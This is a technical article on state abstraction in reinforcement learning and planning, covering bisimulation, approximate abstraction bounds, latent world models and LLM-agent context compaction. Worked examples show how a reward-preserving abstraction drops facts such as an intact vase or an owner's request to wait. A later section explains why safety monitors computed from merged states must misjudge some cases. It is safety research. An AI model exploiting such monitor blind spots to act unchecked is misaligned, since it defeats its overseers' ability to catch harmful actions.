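# Safety-relevant information lost when agents plan over abstracted states

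## Planning over abstracted states

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing actions by predicting their outcomes. The system that plans, called the agent, makes these predictions from a description of its situation. A full description is usually too large to use, so agents plan over a coarser one. A delivery robot, for example, may track which room it is in but ignore the colour of the walls, the time of day and anything standing in the hall. The full description is called the ground state. A state abstraction is a function that maps each ground state to an abstract state, and several ground states usually map to the same one. The agent then plans as if ground states that share an abstract state were identical.

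There is a good deal of theory on when an agent can merge states in this way without losing reward, the number it tries to maximize. People also care about whether the agent does damage along the way and whether it stops when asked. A description of the state that is good enough for collecting reward may leave out the information relevant to these concerns.

### The decision problem

The standard model of an agent's choices over time is the Markov decision process. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, builds it from six parts:

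- a set of states $S$, the possible configurations of the world;
- a set of actions $A$;
- a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a reward function $R(s, a, s')$, the number the agent receives for that step;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, which shrinks a reward once for every step of delay;
- a probability for each possible starting state.

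"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to every state (or a probability to each action). Its value in a state is the expected discounted sum of future reward,

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\right],$$

where $r_k$ is the reward on the $k$-th step from $s$ onwards. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state. In planning, the agent already has $T$ and $R$ and only has to compute. In reinforcement learning it has to find out about them from experience.

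In this example, a robot carries a parcel from a start position to a goal. It can go through a hall, which takes 2 moves, or take a detour, which takes 4. The 6 positions are the start, the hall, three on the detour, and the goal. At each step the robot moves to a neighbouring position or stays put, and it can always go back the way it came until delivery ends the episode. The only reward is 10 for delivery. The robot breaks a vase when it enters the narrow hall, but it does no damage on the detour.

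With a discount factor of 0.9, the short route through the hall earns its reward of 10 on the second move, which is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ at the start. The detour earns the same reward on the fourth move, which is worth $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$. An optimal policy therefore takes the hall, which is worth 1.71 more.

The ground state includes the robot's position, whether the vase is intact, and whether the owner has asked the robot to wait, which gives $6 \times 2 \times 2 = 24$ combinations. The two combinations with the robot in the hall and the vase intact never occur during a delivery, because entering the hall breaks the vase. Neither the vase's condition nor the owner's request affects which position a move leads to or the reward for it.

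### From ground states to cells and back

The abstraction, written $\phi$, keeps the position and drops the other two facts, so the 24 ground states fall into 6 groups of four. Each group is a cell, the set of ground states that share one abstract state. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses this term, while Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) call the same set a fiber in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*.

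To plan over cells the agent needs transitions and rewards between cells, and it has them only between ground states. Abel fills the gap by averaging. Each ground state $s$ gets a weight $w(s)$, the weights in a cell add up to 1, and the probability of going from cell $c$ to cell $c'$ is

$$T_\phi(c' \mid c, a) = \sum_{s \in c} w(s) \sum_{s' \in c'} T(s' \mid s, a).$$

Rewards average in the same manner. The result is a smaller Markov decision process, and ordinary planning methods run on it unchanged.

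The averaged model generally depends on the weights and can be wrong. When Abel merges one row of squares in a grid, no Markov model over the merged squares can predict every path exactly, because the next position depends on which square the agent occupies. For the delivery robot, however, any choice of weights yields the same 6-cell model, because all four ground states in a cell allow the same moves to the same cells with the same rewards.

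Value iteration is a standard way to solve it. The method starts with a value of 0 in every cell and sweeps through the cells repeatedly. Each sweep sets a cell's value to the highest that any one action gives, counting the immediate reward plus 0.9 times the current value of the cell it leads to. After the first sweep, the hall and the last position on the detour have a value of 10, since both are one move from delivery. After the second, the start and the middle of the detour have a value of 9. The third gives 8.1 to the first position on the detour, where going on and turning back are equally good. A fourth sweep changes nothing, and the plan is to take the best action in each cell.

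To carry out the abstract policy, the robot applies $\phi$ to its ground state before each move and looks up the action for the resulting cell. Suppose the robot is at the start, the vase is intact, and the owner is asking it to wait. Applying $\phi$ leaves only "start", and the action for that cell moves the robot into the hall. The policy over ground states is $\pi_\phi(\phi(s))$, so it must pick the same action in all four states of a cell.

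Dearden and Boutilier, in *Abstraction and Approximate Decision Theoretic Planning*, present this direct use of an abstract plan as an advantage over older planning methods, in which an abstract solution could only guide the search for a detailed one. They also suggest a middle course, in which the abstract plan supplies default reactions and the agent, when it has time, searches ahead through the ground states to improve on them. The ground states include the facts that the abstraction dropped, but the search ranks what it finds by the same reward, so a fact with no bearing on reward still has no bearing on the choice.

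### Why agents abstract

Planning over six cells takes less computation than planning over 24 states. According to Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's survey *Reinforcement Learning*, one sweep of value iteration takes on the order of $|A||S|^2$ steps, because for every action it may have to consider every pair of states. That is 576 pairs per action for the ground states and 36 for the cells.

A factor of 16 hardly matters at this size. The trouble is the growth. A problem with $d$ variables of $n$ values each has $n^d$ states, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats under the name Richard Bellman gave it in 1957, the curse of dimensionality. Add ten more yes-or-no facts about the house, and the robot's 24 ground states become 24,576, with some 604 million pairs per action. The position-only abstraction still has 6 cells. (In practice one move leads to only a few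 places, and a planner that exploits this does far better than the square. It still has to visit every state.)

Learning has a cost of its own, in data. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, work out how many sampled steps an agent needs to estimate the value of one fixed policy to within $\varepsilon$ in every state, when it may sample from any state it likes and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Up to logarithmic factors the answer is

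$$\frac{|S|}{(1-\gamma)^3 \varepsilon^2},$$

and in the worst case no method does better. The number of states enters in plain proportion, so a quarter of the states means roughly a quarter of the data, provided the cells themselves behave like the states of a Markov decision process, as the robot's do.

Abel (2019), in *A Theory of State Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning*, says an abstraction should speed up planning and learning, preserve the quality of solutions, and be easy to construct. Quality here means value under the given reward. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) has the same goal, that a policy that is optimal over the groups should remain optimal in the ground states. Abstractions that achieve this, exactly or nearly, are value-preserving. There are several classes of them, and keeping only the robot's position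 is value-preserving by any of the usual tests.

### Three forms of abstraction

The oldest way to build an abstraction is to group states by hand. In one of Abel's examples, an agent has to walk down a wide hallway to an exit at the far end. On a grid $N$ squares wide and $M$ long, only the distance along the hallway matters, so a designer can drop the sideways coordinate and reduce the $N \times M$ states to $M$. In another example, a hiker finds the way back to a tent with a map of six places. The map omits the weather and the hiker's physical condition, and Abel grants that six states would be far too few for some problems.

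Dearden and Boutilier automate the abstraction with a program that deletes facts from the problem description when their effect on value is negligible. In its basic version, the program keeps any fact that can influence a fact already found relevant. On the delivery problem, this sensible method removes both the vase and the owner's request, since neither affects the reward or how the agent reaches it, and produces the position-only map.

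A robot with a camera receives pixels, not a list of facts from which some can be deleted. A neural network called an encoder learns to turn each image into a short vector of numbers, the latent state. A second network learns to predict the next latent state from the current one and an action. Together, the two networks form a latent world model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) with popularising the idea, which the systems PlaNet and Dreamer then developed.

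*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a small one, with about 15 million parameters. It trains on recorded images and actions, without rewards. One part of the training objective penalises errors in predicting the next latent state. With this part alone, the model could predict perfectly but uselessly by mapping every image to the same vector (in the terms above, an abstraction with a single cell). A second part therefore pushes the latent states to spread out in a Gaussian distribution. To plan, the system encodes the current image and a picture of the goal, tries many action sequences in the predictor, and refines the ones whose final latent state is closest to that of the goal. It carries out the first few actions, then replans from a new image.

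Latent states are continuous, so two images rarely receive exactly the same vector. Mootz and colleagues therefore group nearby latent states whenever they count anything. Even without exact matches, planning is affected much as if the states had been merged, because a plan's score depends on the outcome only through its latent state. Two outcomes with nearly the same latent state get nearly the same score, however much they differ otherwise.

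Planning over abstracted states saves a lot of time. Maes and colleagues report that their world model plans up to 48 times faster than those built on large pre-trained vision networks. In robot tests in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), choosing one action took 16 seconds with a latent world model and 4 minutes with a model that generates video. At 4 minutes per action, picking up an object and putting it down takes over an hour. The latent model also did better at every skill tested.

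Agents built on large language models usually keep their state as a text history, adding every observation and action to it and feeding it all back to the model at each step. The history eventually outgrows the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. The older part is then replaced, usually with a summary, in a process called compaction. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) prints one summariser's instructions, which include the warning that "the agent will only see your summary". The instructions require the task and the progress on it, the files examined or changed, the main observations, errors and decisions, and the remaining work, but have no separate entry for a request from the owner to hold off.

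Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, make the link to state abstraction explicit: the history is the state, and a compact record is its abstraction. They search for a short program that updates the record after every step,

$$s_t = \phi(s_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1}),$$

from the previous record, the new observation $o_t$ and the last action, after which the agent discards the raw text. For one family of simulated household tasks, the program they found tracks where the agent is, which places it has searched, where the target is, what the agent holds and which phase of the task it has reached. The text the model reads at each step shrank from 281 tokens (word fragments) to 82, a cut of 71%, while success went from 100% to 96%. Other tasks hardly compress at all; one that involves finding two objects allowed a cut of just 7%. Across all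 ten task families and three evaluation runs, Chittepu and colleagues detect no systematic difference in success.

They count a record as good if the agent keeps at least 90% of the success rate it has with the full history. They chose this over requiring the same behaviour partly because the looser test permits shorter records, and they note that an agent using a record that passes may act differently and still succeed. The original instruction is kept because it sits in the prompt, outside the record. Anything a person adds midway would arrive as an observation and would last only if the program happens to store it.

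### Reward and harm

The delivery robot's 6 cells could have come from a designer's floor plan, an encoder that captures little besides location, or a running note that reads "parcel aboard, at the start". The reward is the same in each case and does not account for the vase.

Accounting for the vase requires a second function, a harm function, which scores damage on ground states or on the transitions between them, whether or not the reward includes that damage. For the robot, the harm function is 1 on any step in which the vase breaks and 0 on every other step. If the vase starts intact, the two routes compare as follows.

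| Route | Moves | Value at the start | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the hall | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Detour | 4 | 7.29 | 0 |

Breaking the vase is a side effect, a change the agent causes that its task did not require. The agent's reward does not account for this harm. Mootz and colleagues similarly separate a robot's safety from its task. They define failure as a set of true states of the system, and they label each recorded step by whether a backup controller could still keep the robot safe afterwards, regardless of the planner's goal.

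Abel adopts as a working assumption the reward hypothesis, due to Richard Sutton and Michael Littman, that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Someone who accepts it can object that a harm worth avoiding belongs in the reward, so a reward that omits the vase is the wrong reward. That may be right, but a designer picks an abstraction to suit the reward at hand. If the vase turns out to matter later, or matters only to somebody who had no part in writing the reward, the 6-cell abstraction is already in place.

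The planner calculates both numbers correctly over those cells, 9 for the hall and 7.29 for the detour. What can it no longer take into account?

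## Which abstractions preserve value

When ground states are merged into one abstract state, the planner can no longer take into account any fact on which they differ. The rule for merging states determines which facts are lost. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts the rules in use at the time into five classes and orders them from finest to coarsest.

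Most of these rules compare action values. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the action value when the policy followed afterwards is optimal, and the highest $Q^*$ in a state is its optimal value, $V^*(s)$. For the delivery robot in the hall, for example, $Q^*$ is 10 for going on to the goal, $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ for staying put, and $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$ for turning back.

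### Five rules for merging states

Bisimulation is the strictest rule. Two states may share a cell only if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each cell:

$$R(s_1,a) = R(s_2,a), \qquad \sum_{s' \in c} T(s' \mid s_1,a) = \sum_{s' \in c} T(s' \mid s_2,a) \quad \text{for every action } a \text{ and cell } c.$$

Bisimulation lets grouped states lead to different next states, as long as those next states fall in the same cells. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) traces the idea to Kemeny and Snell's 1960 work on lumpability, the condition under which a coarse-grained Markov chain is still a Markov chain. Li and colleagues call the rule model-irrelevance. Many authors use the two names interchangeably, but *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* treats bisimulation as the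 wider notion, which allows coarser cells.

The definition is circular, because the condition for forming cells mentions the cells. Dean and Givan, in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, avoid this with an algorithm that takes any starting partition and finds the coarsest refinement of it that satisfies the transition condition. The delivery robot's six positions form a ring that runs clockwise from the start through the hall to the goal, then back along the detour to the start. Grouping positions by their rewards gives four groups, because moving clockwise from the hall earns 10, moving anticlockwise from the last detour position before the goal earns 10, the goal ends the episode, and the other three positions earn nothing. The algorithm then separates those three, because a clockwise move from the start leads to the hall, an anticlockwise move from the middle of the detour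 leads to its last position, and neither move from the first detour position leads to either of those places. It stops with six cells, one for each position, and neither the vase nor the owner's request ever causes a split.

A looser rule than bisimulation merges states whose action values agree under every policy. At a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 9 now is worth as much as a reward of 10 one step later. If the agent makes no choice in between, this rule can merge two states that differ only in which of these rewards they give, whereas bisimulation cannot.

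The ordering requires bisimulation to be a special case of this rule, but it isn't if "every policy" is unrestricted, as in Abel's definition. For example, a policy could have the robot stand still while the owner is asking it to wait and head for the hall otherwise. Under this policy, staying put at the start has an action value of 0 if a request is pending and 8.1 if not, yet bisimulation merges the two states. The ordering holds if "every policy" means every policy that acts the same way in all states of a cell, which excludes a policy of obeying the owner.

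The remaining rules depend only on optimal behaviour. One merges states if $Q^*(s_1,a) = Q^*(s_2,a)$ for every action. Another requires only that the states have the same best action and the same value $V^*$. The coarsest requires only that they have the same best action.

*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, uses a small grid world that separates these three. Each state consists of a colour, a counter and two coordinates. Besides moving, the agent can advance the counter for a penalty of 1, or advance the colour for a penalty of 1 plus the current colour number. Neither is ever worth doing. Merging by optimal action values drops the counter but keeps the colour, because the colour affects the penalty for advancing it. Merging by best action and value drops both, so the abstract state no longer records how large that penalty would be. Merging by best action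 alone drops the counter, the colour and one of the coordinates.

An abstraction that satisfies one of the five rules also satisfies all the looser ones. Walsh and colleagues restate what Li and colleagues proved about planning over the cells and about Q-learning. Q-learning is a standard method that, after every step, moves its estimate of an action's value slightly towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

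| States in a cell share | Does planning over the cells give an optimal policy? | Does Q-learning over the cells? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions between cells (bisimulation) | Yes | Yes |
| Action values under all policies | Yes | Yes |
| Optimal action values | Yes | Yes |
| Best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though its estimates may not settle unless the agent explores with a fixed policy |
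| Best action | Not always | Not always |

The planning result for best action and value follows from assigning each cell the optimal value that its states share. In the averaged model, the shared best action earns exactly that value, because it does so in every state of the cell, and no other action averages more. The cell values therefore solve the abstract problem, and the best action in a cell is the best action in each of its states. The argument also covers the three finer rules, because abstractions that satisfy them satisfy this one too.

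This argument fails when the grouped states share only their best action. Suppose a robot carrying a crate is at a fork, with a customer to the left and a depot to the right. Turning right gives an immediate reward of 1, and turning left gives none. The best action at either place is to unload, which ends the episode and gives a reward of 10 at the customer's door but 2 at the depot. With a discount factor of 0.9, turning left is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ and turning right is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8$.

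Merging by best action puts the customer and the depot in one cell. If they have equal weights, unloading in that cell earns 6 on average, so the planner values left at 5.4 and right at 6.4, and the robot turns right. Changing the weights does not help, because both turns now lead to the same cell and the value of right is always exactly 1 higher.

The cells can still express the optimal policy (turn left, then unload), but planning over them does not find it. This is why Abel's thesis can list a value loss of 0 for this rule and also state the theorem that it can lose the optimal policy. The value loss is that of the best policy the cells can express, whereas the theorem is about the policy that planning over the cells returns.

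The averaged model also gives no indication of how wrong its value is. According to *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026), that value can be arbitrarily far above or below the true one. Two other constructions, one based on intervals and one on a game, instead produce worst-case and best-case values that bound the true one. At the fork, the range for unloading would be 2 to 10, so the designer could at least see that the cell is too coarse. A planner that maximises the worst case would still turn right, because the worst-case value of doing so is 2.8, compared with 1.8 for the alternative.

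### Mapping actions as well as states

All five rules match actions by name. A clockwise move from the hall delivers the parcel, but a clockwise move from the last position on the detour leads away from the goal, so none of the rules merges these two positions. Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis supervised by Andrew Barto, bases abstraction on homomorphisms, which can translate the actions too. A homomorphism has a function $e$ from ground states to abstract states and, for each ground state $s$, a function $g_s$ from actions to abstract actions. The abstract problem must reproduce the rewards and the transitions between cells:

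$$R'(e(s), g_s(a)) = R(s,a), \qquad T'(c' \mid e(s), g_s(a)) = \sum_{s' \in c'} T(s' \mid s,a).$$

If every $g_s$ leaves the actions unchanged, this is bisimulation. In either case, an optimal abstract policy translates back into an optimal policy for the ground states.

The robot's ring is symmetrical about the line through the goal and the first position on the detour. Renaming the two directions "towards the goal by the nearer side" and "the other way" lets the ring fold in half, merging the hall with the last position on the detour and the start with the middle one. Planning over the four remaining cells still gives the start its correct value of 9. But the cell next to the goal now covers both the hall, where the vase stands, and the last position on the detour, where there is nothing to break.

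A homomorphism requires equal transition probabilities. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* replaces this with a weaker, linear condition. Each abstract state is a probability distribution over ground states, and every next-state distribution must be a linear combination of these distributions. Suppose each action in each state leads to one of three next-state distributions, $k_1$, $k_2$ or an even mixture of the two. A homomorphism needs at least three abstract states to distinguish these, but the linear condition needs only two. When the condition holds, the value of an abstract state is the average of the ground-state values, weighted by its distribution.

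The policy in this method is still defined over ground states, but evaluating it takes less computation. With $|U|$ abstract states, the dominant term falls from the order of $|S|^3$ to $|U||S|^2 + |U|^3$. Because the policy can depend on the full ground state, an agent trained this way could still respond to the owner's request, but nothing in the reward would encourage it to do so. When the linear condition fails, a policy's estimated and true performance differ by at most an error term divided by $1-\gamma$. A second version of the algorithm adjusts the policy and the abstraction together to raise the minimum performance that this bound guarantees.

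Homomorphisms also usually require the abstract problem to be a Markov decision process. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) drops that requirement because abstractions can be much smaller without it.

### Merging states that are nearly alike

Outside tidy examples, two situations seldom have exactly the same action values, and exact rules merge little. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore merge states if their optimal action values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action. With rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that a policy that is optimal over the cells loses at most

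$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

from any ground state. The proof has three steps:

1. Averaging within a cell shifts an action value by at most $\varepsilon$. The same error enters again at the next step, discounted by $\gamma$, and so on, which adds up to at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.
2. A bad action can therefore look better than it is by that amount, while the best action looks worse by the same amount. Choosing wrongly once costs at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.
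3. The agent may choose wrongly at every step. The discounted sum of these costs brings in a second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

(Abel's thesis multiplies the bound by the largest reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 this makes no difference, and in general the proof does not need it, because $\varepsilon$ is already in units of value.)

The second factor can make the bound too loose to be useful. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is $0.02/0.0001 = 200$, but an agent that earns the maximum reward of 1 at every step collects only $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. No policy can lose more than that, so the bound guarantees nothing. Abel and colleagues note that this happens whenever the bound reaches $1/(1-\gamma)$, which it does when $\varepsilon$ is at least $(1-\gamma)/2$, or 0.005 here. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, or one percent of the maximum, the action values in a cell would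 have to agree to within 0.00005.

In practice the loss can be much smaller. Abel and colleagues solved several small problems with $\gamma = 0.95$, merged states greedily at increasing values of $\varepsilon$, and measured how well the resulting policies performed. In Taxi, where the agent has to deliver passengers to their destinations, the policy lost no value at $\varepsilon = 0.02$, although the bound allowed a loss of 16 out of a possible 20. At somewhat larger $\varepsilon$, both the number of cells and the value dropped sharply. They attribute this to the agent being rewarded only for reaching the goal, so that it earns nothing once the cells lack something essential to getting there. In a random problem with 100 states, where no two states had identical action values, the value declined gradually because many policies were nearly optimal.

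There is also something odd about merging by optimal action values to save work, since finding those values means solving the problem first. Abel and colleagues also treat an approximate form of bisimulation, which needs only the rewards and transitions. If the rewards in a cell differ by at most $\varepsilon_R$ and the probabilities of reaching any given cell by at most $\varepsilon_T$, the loss is at most

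$$\frac{2\varepsilon_R + 2\gamma\varepsilon_T(|S_\phi|-1)}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $|S_\phi|$ is the number of cells. (The 2016 version had a third factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Abel credits Taïga and colleagues with finding the mistake in the proof and tightening the result.) With six cells, both tolerances at 0.01 and $\gamma = 0.99$, this comes to 1,190, against a possible loss of 100. Two further rules compare how a state's action values relate to one another and not how large they are, so they can merge states with different stakes. Their bounds are larger again, and one of the proofs replaces $e^x$ with $1+x$, which is accurate only for action values near zero.

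Approximate rules also create a practical problem. One state may be within $\varepsilon$ of a second, and the second within $\varepsilon$ of a third, while the first and third are too far apart to merge. Finding the smallest set of cells is then NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Abel avoids this by dividing the range of possible values into intervals of width $d$ and merging two states if, for every action, their values fall in the same interval. The loss bound is the same with $d$ in place of $\varepsilon$, and the cells can be built by comparing every pair of states once. This can produce up to $2^{|A|}$ times as many cells as the smallest solution, since an interval boundary may split a cell once for each action.

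Stricter rules for merging states have better bounds. *A Foundational Theory of Quantitative Abstraction* (2025) merges states according to a distance that measures how differently they behave, and limits the loss to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. This would be 2 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, although $\varepsilon$ here is a distance in behaviour rather than a difference in optimal action values. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) shows a limit to such improvements. It bounds the value that merging can lose in one episode and proves that the bound is tight up to a constant factor, so losses of that order do occur in the worst case.

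A designer needs to know how much value a particular grouping of states loses. *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (2026) splits this loss into the error from giving all states in a group a single value and the loss from making them share a choice of action. Both parts depend on the optimal values, which are unknown at first, so the method estimates the loss as it runs and splits or merges groups to reduce it. Making the groups finer does not reliably help. In classical planning, where actions have certain outcomes, a finer abstraction can only improve the bound computed from it. Tagorti, Scherrer and colleagues expected the same to hold when outcomes involve chance, but report in *Abstraction Pathologies In Markov Decision Processes* that it does not.

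Abstract states can be much coarser if differences between states are weighted by how often the agent visits those states. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such weights to collapse an entire chain task into a single abstract state, whereas merging by action values would have to keep the positions separate. But the weights come from one policy. A state that this policy rarely reaches has little effect on the abstraction, however different it is, and the same abstraction may fit another policy poorly.

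### Learning over the cells

An agent that has to learn may not find a good policy even if planning over the cells would. Abel shows this with three states in a row, where the agent can move left, move right or loop in place. Looping gives a reward of 0.001 in the first two states and 1 in the third. With a discount factor of 0.95, the best policy from the first state is to move right twice and then loop forever, which has a value of $0.95^2 \times 20 = 18.05$. If the first two states are merged, they can still share the optimal action, because moving right is best in both. Planning over the averaged model with equal weights finds that action.

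The learner in the example is R-Max, an algorithm that assumes the maximum reward for any action it has not yet tried often enough. This drives the agent to try everything, and without the abstraction, the agent is guaranteed to make only a limited number of mistakes. When several actions look equally good, this version cycles through them in the order left, right, loop. From the first state, left leaves the agent where it is, right takes it to the middle state, and loop keeps it there. The next left takes it back to the first state, and the cycle repeats.

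The agent therefore moves right only from the first state, never from the middle one. After enough trials, moving right always leads to the same cell in the learned model. Looping for a reward of 0.001 per step then seems best, and it is worth 0.02 in total. Abel ran the experiment 50 times for 250 steps each, and R-Max with the abstraction did not come close to a good policy. Shrinking the small reward can make the failure arbitrarily bad.

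The planning theorems assume fixed weights on the ground states in a cell. When an agent learns from experience, the weights depend on which states it visits, so they shift as its behaviour changes. Abel proves that learning through an abstraction can therefore lead to different trajectories from learning in the averaged model. Exact bisimulation avoids this problem because all the states in a cell produce the same statistics about rewards and next cells, regardless of which ones the agent visits.

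### Abstractions for many tasks

An agent that meets a stream of related tasks needs an abstraction that works for all of them. Walsh and colleagues sample tasks, build an abstraction for each, and keep every variable that matters in at least one task. With enough sampled tasks, the planning guarantees also hold for new ones. They acknowledge that a small sample may miss a variable that an unusual task requires.

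Abel accepts such failures and tries to bound their cost. The tasks share their states and actions, while their rewards and transitions come from a fixed probability distribution. The abstraction merges two states if the merging rule holds for them in all but a fraction $\delta$ of tasks. Let $\tau$ be the most that the rule can cost in a single task, and $V_{\max}$ the largest possible value. Abel's bound on the expected loss is then

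$$(1-3\delta)\,\tau + 3\delta\, V_{\max}.$$

The printed formula also multiplies the first term by $\varepsilon$, but the proof does not produce this factor. The second term covers the tasks where the cells are wrong and the agent may lose all the value. With $\delta = 0.1$, the setting in Abel's experiments, this term is 30% of the largest possible value. Estimating to within 0.1 how often the rule holds takes about 300 sampled tasks, and for rules based on optimal action values, each of these tasks must already be solved.

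The failures may also be less rare than the formula suggests, because the proof treats one pair of states at a time. For example, suppose an agent moves through a ring of 100 rooms, and in each task one room, chosen at random, has a hole in the floor. The agent has to jump in that room and walk in all the others. It earns 1 for each room it gets through, and a wrong choice ends the episode. Any two rooms have identical action values unless one has the hole, which happens in 2% of tasks, so with $\delta = 0.02$ all 100 rooms merge into one cell. An agent that has to act the same way in every room does best by walking, and in every task it eventually falls into the hole. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the average loss is about 63% of the largest possible value, while the formula gives an upper bound of 6%. A sound version would have to account for all the merged pairs at once, with a smaller $\delta$ for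 larger problems.

In Abel's experiments, such abstractions helped when the tasks included irrelevant details. One set of tasks used a grid of four rooms with the goal in one of three corners, and gave the agent an action that repainted the building in a random colour. Colour affected neither rewards nor movement, and agents learned faster with the abstraction. In a larger version without the repainting action, merging removed only about 50 of 200 states and learning hardly changed. A hand-made abstraction that treated each room as a single cell ruined learning.

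### One reward, or a stated set

Every guarantee in this section takes the reward as given. Bisimulation compares rewards directly, and the other rules compare action values, which are sums of rewards. A guarantee for "all policies" still covers only one reward function. The abstractions for many tasks cover a range of rewards, but only those in the sample or the distribution. In the four rooms, an abstraction that omits colour would score no worse on any of these measures even if the agent repeatedly repainted the building.

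The guarantees also weaken when the reward depends on something the agent cannot observe. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) gives a bound for agents that merge histories with nearly the same observable consequences, and applies it to a standard test problem in which one of two doors hides a tiger. Opening that door carries a penalty of 100, so the reward depends on where the tiger is, not just on what the agent has observed, and the bound is vacuous. If the reward depends only on observations, the exact version of the abstraction preserves value perfectly.

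The same cells remain valid for any new reward that is the same for all the states in a cell, because the transition half of bisimulation does not involve rewards. The delivery robot's six cells would still work if the owner moved the 10 points to another position or subtracted points for every step on the detour. They would fail for a penalty on breaking the vase, because that penalty depends on whether the vase is still intact when the robot enters the hall.

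## Harms that a value-preserving abstraction can hide

If the reward includes no penalty for breaking the vase, the position-only map is an exact bisimulation, because neither the vase's condition nor the owner's request affects the robot's moves or reward. A plan that is optimal over the six cells is then optimal in all 24 ground states.

But the harm function can take different values within a cell. Moving from the start into the hall scores 1 if the vase is intact and 0 if it is already broken. Both states belong to the cell "start", so no function of the cell and the action alone can match the harm function.

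The same can happen with any fact that affects neither the reward nor the facts on which the reward depends. Dean and Givan's algorithm always drops such a fact, because it looks for the coarsest partition that works. A harm that depends on that fact then varies between states in the same cell.

### One answer per cell

Mootz and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the latent state for ground state $x$, and let $r$ be any function of the latent state and a proposed action $u$. Then

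$$\Phi(x) = \Phi(x') \quad \Rightarrow \quad r(\Phi(x), u) = r(\Phi(x'), u) \quad \text{for every } u,$$

because $r$ depends on $x$ only through $\Phi(x)$. They call a cell contaminated for an action if the action is safe from one of its states and unsafe from another. Any yes-or-no check that depends only on the cell and the action is wrong for at least one state in a contaminated cell. The cell "start" is contaminated for the move into the hall. A monitor that approves this move is wrong when the vase is intact, and a monitor that refuses it is wrong when the vase is already broken.

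This applies to anything computed from the cell, including the planner's choice of action, a penalty for side effects and a safety monitor. Choosing actions at random doesn't help, because the probabilities are the same for every state in the cell. Checking the model's predictions against what happens next doesn't help either, because the six-cell model predicts the robot's next position perfectly whether or not the vase breaks.

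The robot could still protect the vase by never entering the hall, a rule that depends only on the robot's position. This would reduce the value of each delivery by 1.71, even when the vase is already broken. The abstraction prevents the robot from limiting the detour to deliveries when the vase is intact.

A monitor that remembers earlier cells can sometimes do better. If the robot went through the hall yesterday and nobody has replaced the vase, the record of its positions implies that the vase is broken. Memory doesn't help on the robot's first delivery in an unfamiliar house, because there is no history yet. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) shows that memory can also fail when there is a history. It uses a hidden quantity that grows over time to construct a safe run and an unsafe run with identical histories of latent states and actions, so no function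 of the history can distinguish them. The paper concludes that the gap closes only if the encoder keeps different information.

Mootz and colleagues point out that a second encoder can recover information that the first one dropped, but not information that the sensors never captured. If two ground states produce the same observation, every encoder that takes this observation as input gives them the same latent state.

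### When the reward is at fault, and when the abstraction is

The robot would still break the vase if it planned over all 24 ground states, because the fault is in the reward. The hall would still be worth 9 and the detour 7.29, so the robot would go through the hall.

Now suppose that the reward includes a penalty of 3 for breaking the vase, charged on the move into the hall, and that the vase is intact in half of all deliveries. The routes then have these values at the start:

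| Route | Vase intact | Vase already broken | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the hall | $9 - 3 = 6$ | 9 | 7.5 |
| Detour | 7.29 | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| Better of the two | 7.29 | 9 | 8.145 |

A planner with the full state takes the detour when the vase is intact and the hall when the vase is broken. A planner over the six cells must choose the same route in both cases. The abstract model averages rewards within a cell, so entering the hall has an average penalty of 1.5. The hall is then worth $9 - 1.5 = 7.5$, more than the detour, so the planner always takes the hall and breaks the vase whenever it is intact.

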